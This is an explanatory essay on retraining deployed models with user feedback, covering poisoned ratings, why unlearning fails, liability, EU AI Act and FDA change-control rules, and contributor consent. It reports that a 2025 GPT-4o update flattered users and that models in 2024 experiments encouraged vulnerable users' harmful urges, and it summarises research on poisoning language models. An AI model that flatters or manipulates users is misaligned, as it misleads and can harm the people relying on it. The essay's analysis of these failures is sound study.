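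Research published in 2025 gives little reason to rely on machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data across several kinds of attack, even with ample computing power.

Knowledge that unlearning seems to have removed can also return. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other skills. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Storing the weights with less precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%. An operator that uses unlearning should therefore test the exact version it will serve. These experiments didn't involve feedback from a live product,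 where the bad examples may be harder to identify.

If operators train a separate adapter on each customer's feedback, they can completely remove the influence of one customer's feedback by deleting that adapter, but customers then don't benefit from one another's corrections.

These remedies do not last if the contaminated feedback stays in the pool. Suppose 100 false ratings damaged a model and the operator restores last month's checkpoint. If the next training run includes those ratings, the fault can return. The MIT experiments with false ratings showed that adding honest feedback on other subjects may not prevent this.

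The operator should therefore pause training before it rolls back, then trace the false ratings to the accounts that supplied them and set aside those accounts' other contributions for review. Copies of the false ratings may remain in replay archives, shared notes and any model trained to predict users' ratings. On a site like Pl@ntNet, false identifications may also have raised the trust weights of the people who made them, so the operator has to recalculate those weights and every label that depended on them. Before releasing the next checkpoint, the operator should test it on the inputs that exposed the fault. Testing only the restored model isn't enough, because it will pass even if the cleaned pool still contains enough false feedback to bring the fault back.

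## Who answers for a model that keeps changing

Approval, audit and legal liability usually apply to a fixed product. An inspector tests and certifies one version of a machine, and if it later injures someone, a court can ask whether it was defective when it left the factory. When a deployed model is retrained, each update releases a new version, so the inspector may never have tested the one that made a harmful prediction.

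Good records can show which checkpoint was running, but they don't settle who should answer for a fault in it. The operator chose the reward signal and released the update, the hospital relied on the prediction, and thousands of contributors supplied the feedback. Perhaps none of them intended the fault or knew about it.

### What each party can fairly be held to

It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have known and controlled. By that standard, the operator bears most of the responsibility, because it decides whose feedback counts, how to combine it, which tests an update must pass and when to release it. It could also stop retraining and sell a fixed release. OpenAI's staff didn't intend ChatGPT to flatter people in April 2025, but they chose to reward thumbs-up clicks and had no test for flattery.

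A wrong prediction alone doesn't show that the operator did anything wrong, since every model makes mistakes. If operators had to pay for every new error, some would stop updating, and their models would get worse as the data drifted. An alternative is to judge how careful the operator was, based on whether it tested for foreseeable faults, watched the live model and withdrew a bad update promptly. But a patient harmed by a careful operator's update would then get nothing.

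European law deals with that drawback by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this rule to software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat a retrained model.

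The organisation using the model controls how it is used. A hospital, for example, decides which patients the model assesses, who checks the results and what happens after an alarm. It should keep to the approved use, test the model on its own patients and report faults. But it can't be expected to catch a change that the operator never announced, so the less the operator discloses about its updates, the more responsibility the operator should keep.

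Contributors are responsible for being honest and taking a little care. A volunteer who sincerely misnames a beetle shouldn't answer for the next model's mistakes, because the operator chose the aggregation rule that turned the vote into a label. Penalties for honest errors would also drive away the volunteers who are most aware that they make mistakes. Someone who uses 20 accounts to spread a false name is responsible for the lie, but the operator still has to answer to its users for letting those accounts through so easily.

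The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal duties to providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definitions also cover importers, distributors and other businesses, but they have no category for people who contribute feedback. Someone who rates a chatbot's replies at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

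These roles can pass from one company to another. If a retailer buys a program for ranking job applicants and substantially modifies it, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by supplying technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. But the Act doesn't seem to require the retailer to tell the original provider about the change, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

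Responsibility can also become unclear inside a company when one team collects the feedback, another trains the model and a third approves the release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a retraining loop, a company could sensibly have the head of training own the risks of a new reward signal and have someone who doesn't report to that person check them.

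### What the EU AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams, decides who can get a loan or helps with robot-assisted surgery. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

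According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most listed systems, including those for recruitment and education, carry out their own conformity assessments. Some biometric systems need assessment by an independent body, and products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after release, that meets both of these conditions:

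- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But as CERRE explains, the Commission's general guide to product rules allows manufacturers to skip tests of anything the modification didn't affect.

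Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed those changes at the outset.

For example, the provider of a recruitment program could plan to retrain it every month on new applications of the same kind. The plan might require accuracy to stay above 85% and allow a gap of at most 4 percentage points between the shares of equally qualified men and women who are shortlisted. An update with 87% accuracy and a 3-point gap would stay within the plan, but one with 90% accuracy and a 6-point gap would not, despite its higher accuracy.

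Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, which fits self-updating models better than models that engineers retrain and test each month. But monthly retraining may not need the exception, because changes the provider planned in the initial assessment already fall outside the definition of a substantial modification.

The Act also covers two of the ways retraining goes wrong. Article 15(4), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. Article 15(5) requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

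Article 15(4) applies more clearly to some feedback loops than to others. It plainly covers a recruitment program that favors one group and then trains on the hiring decisions it influenced. It is harder to apply to a hospital alarm whose successful warnings make the danger signs look harmless in the records, because the alarm's own output isn't biased. A regulator could reasonably read the rule to include this case, since the next model's outputs would be biased, but the wording is ambiguous. The article also sets no numerical limit on how much of the training data may depend on the model's own predictions.

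None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. For the listed uses, such as recruitment and education, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendment, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment systems.

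The amendment also changed Article 43. The Commission's page for that article has a warning that it still shows the earlier wording, so a provider planning to rely on the exception should check the official text.

The European Commission must also publish guidelines on substantial modification, and its *Article 96* page shows that the amendment kept this duty. The Commission listed them among its planned guidance in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE was still waiting for them in June 2026, and they don't seem to have appeared by early December.

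### Where a routine update ends

CERRE's report, by the information systems researcher Daniel Schnurr, shows why providers want those guidelines. It imagines a retailer that uses an AI program to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and then considers four changes. There are arguments on both sides of each:

| Change | Why it may be substantial | Why it may be routine |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the program for all its jobs | The original assessment covered only entry-level work | The software and the task are the same |
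| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Results may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people will get interviews | The vendor provided these settings for customers to use |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Accuracy may change a great deal | The vendor may have planned for replacements |

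A provider can avoid some of these arguments by describing future changes broadly in its first assessment. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because it determines who has to do the reassessment later. But a plan as broad as "We will retrain the model to improve it" would defeat the purpose of the rule, because it would cover almost any change and nobody could assess its risks in advance.

A series of small updates can change a system so much that the original assessment no longer describes it, even if each update is too minor to count as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether updates have added up to one, and acknowledges that this would create extra work. That work should be modest for an operator that has kept the originally assessed checkpoint, since it can run that checkpoint and the current version on the same current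 cases. This check would also catch the gradual decline that a gate can miss when it compares each update only with the previous one.

Responsibility is harder to assign when systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second company's program uses that estimate to decide how closely to monitor the patient afterwards. The first company retrains its program, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose one patient's estimated risk falls from 12% to 8%, and the second program sets looser alarm limits for anyone below 10%. The second program could miss a deterioration it would have caught before, although nobody has changed it and the first program has improved.

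Neither company has clearly made a substantial modification. The hospital connected the programs, so it should test them together after an update, but it can do so only if the first company announces the update and gives the hospital time to test. A contract could require the company to do both. Without one, each party could truthfully say that its own part worked as intended.

Live testing is another disputed area. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company that shows an unreleased checkpoint to some users in an A/B test may be researching a new version or deploying a modified system. For high-risk systems, the Act allows supervised real-world tests if there is a testing plan and participants give informed consent. CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models.

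CERRE wants the Commission to avoid unduly strict limits on live tests because they reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. The release of GPT-4o's flattering update showed that this is a sound reason. The position also suits technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. Live tests put the risk on people who often don't know they are taking part. For an ordinary chatbot, the company could at least announce that it runs such tests and let people opt out. In medicine or recruitment, the consent requirement is easier to justify because a bad checkpoint could harm someone's health or keep them from getting a job.

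### How US change control plans work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system, though it covers only medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission before it sells a new device, and again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for certain changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025 and replaced a version from December 2024.

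A plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) and a webinar in which agency staff explained the earlier version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

1. **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same update.
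2. **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, including the results it must achieve.
3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, the combined effect of all the changes, and how the protocol will reduce the risks.

The agency's staff illustrated this with a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination of a patient given a drug to make the images clearer. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels.

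In the first scenario, retraining makes image processing 20% faster, and accuracy remains statistically equivalent to the original model's. The manufacturer can release the update without new permission but must document the change. In the second, the manufacturer wants the model to work with a different dose of the drug. This requires new permission because the plan doesn't mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

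An update must match the plan in both type and results. If the retrained model were 20% faster but missed more cancers than the plan allowed, the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to release it, even though the plan covers changes in speed.

The FDA staff described three kinds of change that generally suit a plan. One is better performance from retraining on new data from the same kind of patients. Another is compatibility with new sources of the same kind of input, such as a different scanner. The third is use in a particular group of patients, once the manufacturer has enough data about them. The staff recommended including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

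Two features protect against gradual decline. First, the impact assessment compares each modified version with the version that has none of the changes, so the starting point stays fixed. Second, a competitor can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the competitor must compare its own device with the version from before any changes under that plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a modified version separately.

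The agency also recommends telling users about changes through the device's labelling, which should mention the plan and, after each update, describe what changed, how the device now performs and how users will hear about updates. This would have helped in the hospital with linked programs if someone there had read the new label and known which other programs used the updated program's output.

The system is optional, and a manufacturer needs to make a new submission to add a plan to a device already on the market. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. But an authorised plan becomes part of the device's authorisation, and a manufacturer that departs from it may need new permission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that manufacturers can seek authorisation for a plan through all three of the agency's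 main routes to market.

It is unclear how much manufacturers use these plans. In January 2025, the agency's staff said they had reviewed submissions with plans, mostly for devices based on machine learning, but they gave no total. They also confirmed that a plan can cover a device that updates its model automatically as it learns. They advised manufacturers to set limits on such updates and to discuss them with the agency first. They didn't name any device that works this way, so their statement doesn't show that any hospital uses one.

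### How the two systems compare

Under both systems, the provider specifies the permitted changes in advance and asks for a new assessment only when it goes beyond them, because a regulator can't inspect every update.

| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | High-risk systems in many fields | Medical devices |
| Who assesses the plan | Often the provider itself, sometimes an independent body | The FDA |
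| Permitted changes | Those the provider determined, assessed and documented at the outset | Those in the plan, if the manufacturer follows its methods and achieves the required results |
| After other changes | New conformity assessment if the change is substantial | New submission if the change is significant |
| Status in December 2026 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | In use |

The FDA's version is easier to apply because the plan has to include methods and required results. A manufacturer can check an update against the plan without debating what "substantial" means. An outside reviewer also examines the plan, whereas a company that sells recruitment software in the EU can usually assess its own. But the AI Act covers far more areas of people's lives, and Article 15(4) identifies feedback loops as a danger. A good European guideline could combine the two approaches by requiring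 the documentation to include a testing protocol as specific as the FDA's.

Neither approach solves the problem of misleading data. Suppose the plan for a hospital alarm requires it to catch 90% of patients who deteriorate. The manufacturer retrains the alarm and tests it on hospital records, where many patients appear healthy because staff responded to the earlier alarms. The new model could pass while giving low risk scores to the patients whom those alarms helped save. A plan for such a device should specify how the manufacturer will obtain test cases that the old model didn't influence, or correct for that influence.

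Frequent retraining also fits poorly with both systems. A plan can permit weekly updates, but for a rare disease the manufacturer might need a year to collect enough new test cases to evaluate one update. The supply of test cases will often be a tighter limit than the law on how quickly a medical model can change.

### What the rules leave out

Most products that are commonly retrained on feedback face neither kind of assessment. An app that identifies beetles isn't normally high-risk, and neither is a coding assistant. CERRE points out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline against which to measure a substantial modification. Even if the high-risk rules had been in force in April 2025, they probably would not have required OpenAI to reassess GPT-4o before releasing the flattering version.

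A chatbot can still enter a high-risk field gradually. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Personnel staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates. The assistant may now influence who gets a job, though no one decided to introduce a recruitment system. If its provider then retrains it on ratings from millions of unrelated conversations, the comparisons could change without anyone in the company noticing.

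Other parts of the AI Act do apply to chatbots. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the 2026 amendment didn't postpone them. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. These bans could matter if a chatbot learned to encourage dependent users' harmful urges, as the models did in the 2024 experiments on susceptible users. It is less certain how the bans would apply to a company that neither intended this behavior nor knew about it. They also don't require a company to test each update for the behavior before release.

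A proportionate rule for large consumer chatbots could borrow the FDA's structure without requiring advance permission. The operator would publish a plan stating which kinds of feedback it trains on, which behaviours it tests before each release and which test results would stop a release. Outside auditors could check whether the operator had followed this plan. A company could set itself easy targets, so the auditors would need to be free to criticise the plan as well as the results.

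### What contributors are owed

Operators owe contributors something in return for their data, even when the service is free. At a minimum, operators should tell people before they give feedback that it may be used to train a model, and what kind of model. A sentence beside the feedback button does this better than a clause in a long privacy policy.

Chatbot companies have treated consent mainly as a setting. In 2025, ChatGPT had a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which let OpenAI train on a user's conversations. It was on by default for personal accounts, but OpenAI didn't train on business customers' conversations by default. If someone turned the setting off but then rated a reply, OpenAI's policy still allowed it to train on the entire conversation. A person who clicks thumbs-down on one bad answer about an illness may not expect to share everything they wrote before it.

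In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The permission switch was on by default. If users agreed, the company could keep their data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. Asking everyone was better than changing the policy silently, but many people accept whatever a pop-up proposes. If neither option were preselected, a user's agreement would be better evidence that they wanted to take part.

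These companies can change their settings at any time, so a person's choice should carry over unless they make a new one. An account holder's consent also doesn't cover the friends, patients and children they ask chatbots about, so operators should remove identifying details before training, whatever setting the account holder has chosen.

Asking for real consent can skew the training data, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. If users with serious illnesses opt out more often, the model will learn less from the conversations in which mistakes do the most harm. An operator can make up for some of this by paying volunteers for separate tests, which is better than making refusal difficult.

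It is harder to let people withdraw their data than to ask for their consent. An operator can delete a conversation and leave it out of future training, but it can't reliably remove the conversation's influence from a model already trained on it. The operator should therefore tell people the cut-off date for each training run. For example, if an iNaturalist member deletes a photograph after iNaturalist has exported the data for its next model, the deletion can only keep the photograph out of the models after that one.

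Withdrawal can also affect other contributors. When people delete an iNaturalist account, the site removes their identifications along with their photographs. If one of only two identifiers leaves, the observation loses its confirmed name, and the other's work no longer produces a usable label. An expert who has named thousands of rare insects could undo much of their colleagues' work by leaving. The site could invite departing members to let it keep their identifications anonymously, as long as it didn't make this a condition of deleting the account.

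### Who should decide how the model changes

iNaturalist's volunteers discovered the limits of their influence in June 2025. The organisation announced a grant of $1.5 million from Google's charitable arm to develop generative AI tools, which could explain why a photograph might show one species and not another. The tools would draw on what members had written about telling species apart. Many members objected strongly, and some deleted their accounts or threatened to. They worried about false explanations, the energy the models would use and the use of their unpaid work for a purpose they hadn't chosen. Scott Loarie, the executive director, responded that the staff disliked low-quality AI text as much as the members did and wouldn't release it on the site.

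Most of these people had accepted for years that their photographs and identifications trained a model to suggest species names. Their anger suggests they saw generating text to explain species as a different purpose. A contributor who agrees to one use of their work hasn't agreed to every later one, even if the terms of service allow it. iNaturalist could have asked its members before it accepted the grant, when a refusal could still have changed the outcome.

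Giving contributors a formal say makes practical sense. They often know where the labels are unreliable, as the mycologists on iNaturalist's forum do, and they can see how a rule works in their own field. They also supply most of the value in a volunteer project. If their only influence is the threat to leave, the operator won't learn about serious objections until it is about to lose some of its best people.

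The argument against shared control is that it can leave nobody responsible. Suppose members vote to accept fungus names after two matching identifications instead of three, and the next model mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one. The operator could blame the vote. The members could reply that they never saw the model's test results and had no power to stop its release. Someone who ate the mushroom could complain to thousands of people, but none of them would have to respond.

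Votes may also represent contributors badly. If 400 people vote in a project with 100,000 members, 201 of them can decide the rule for everyone. The voters are likely to be the most active members, whose needs differ from those of a beginner with a single photograph. An organised group could also swing such a vote, as it could poison a label, and would need even fewer accounts.

Contributors should have the strongest say over what happens to their own work. Using it for a new purpose, such as training a generative model, should require fresh consent from each contributor, even if a majority agrees. An elected panel could propose changes to technical rules, such as how many votes a label needs, and see the evidence behind them. The operator would have to publish its reasons for rejecting a proposal. It should make the final decision on releasing a model, because it runs the tests and can withdraw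 a faulty update. It should also answer for the result, whether or not it took the panel's advice.
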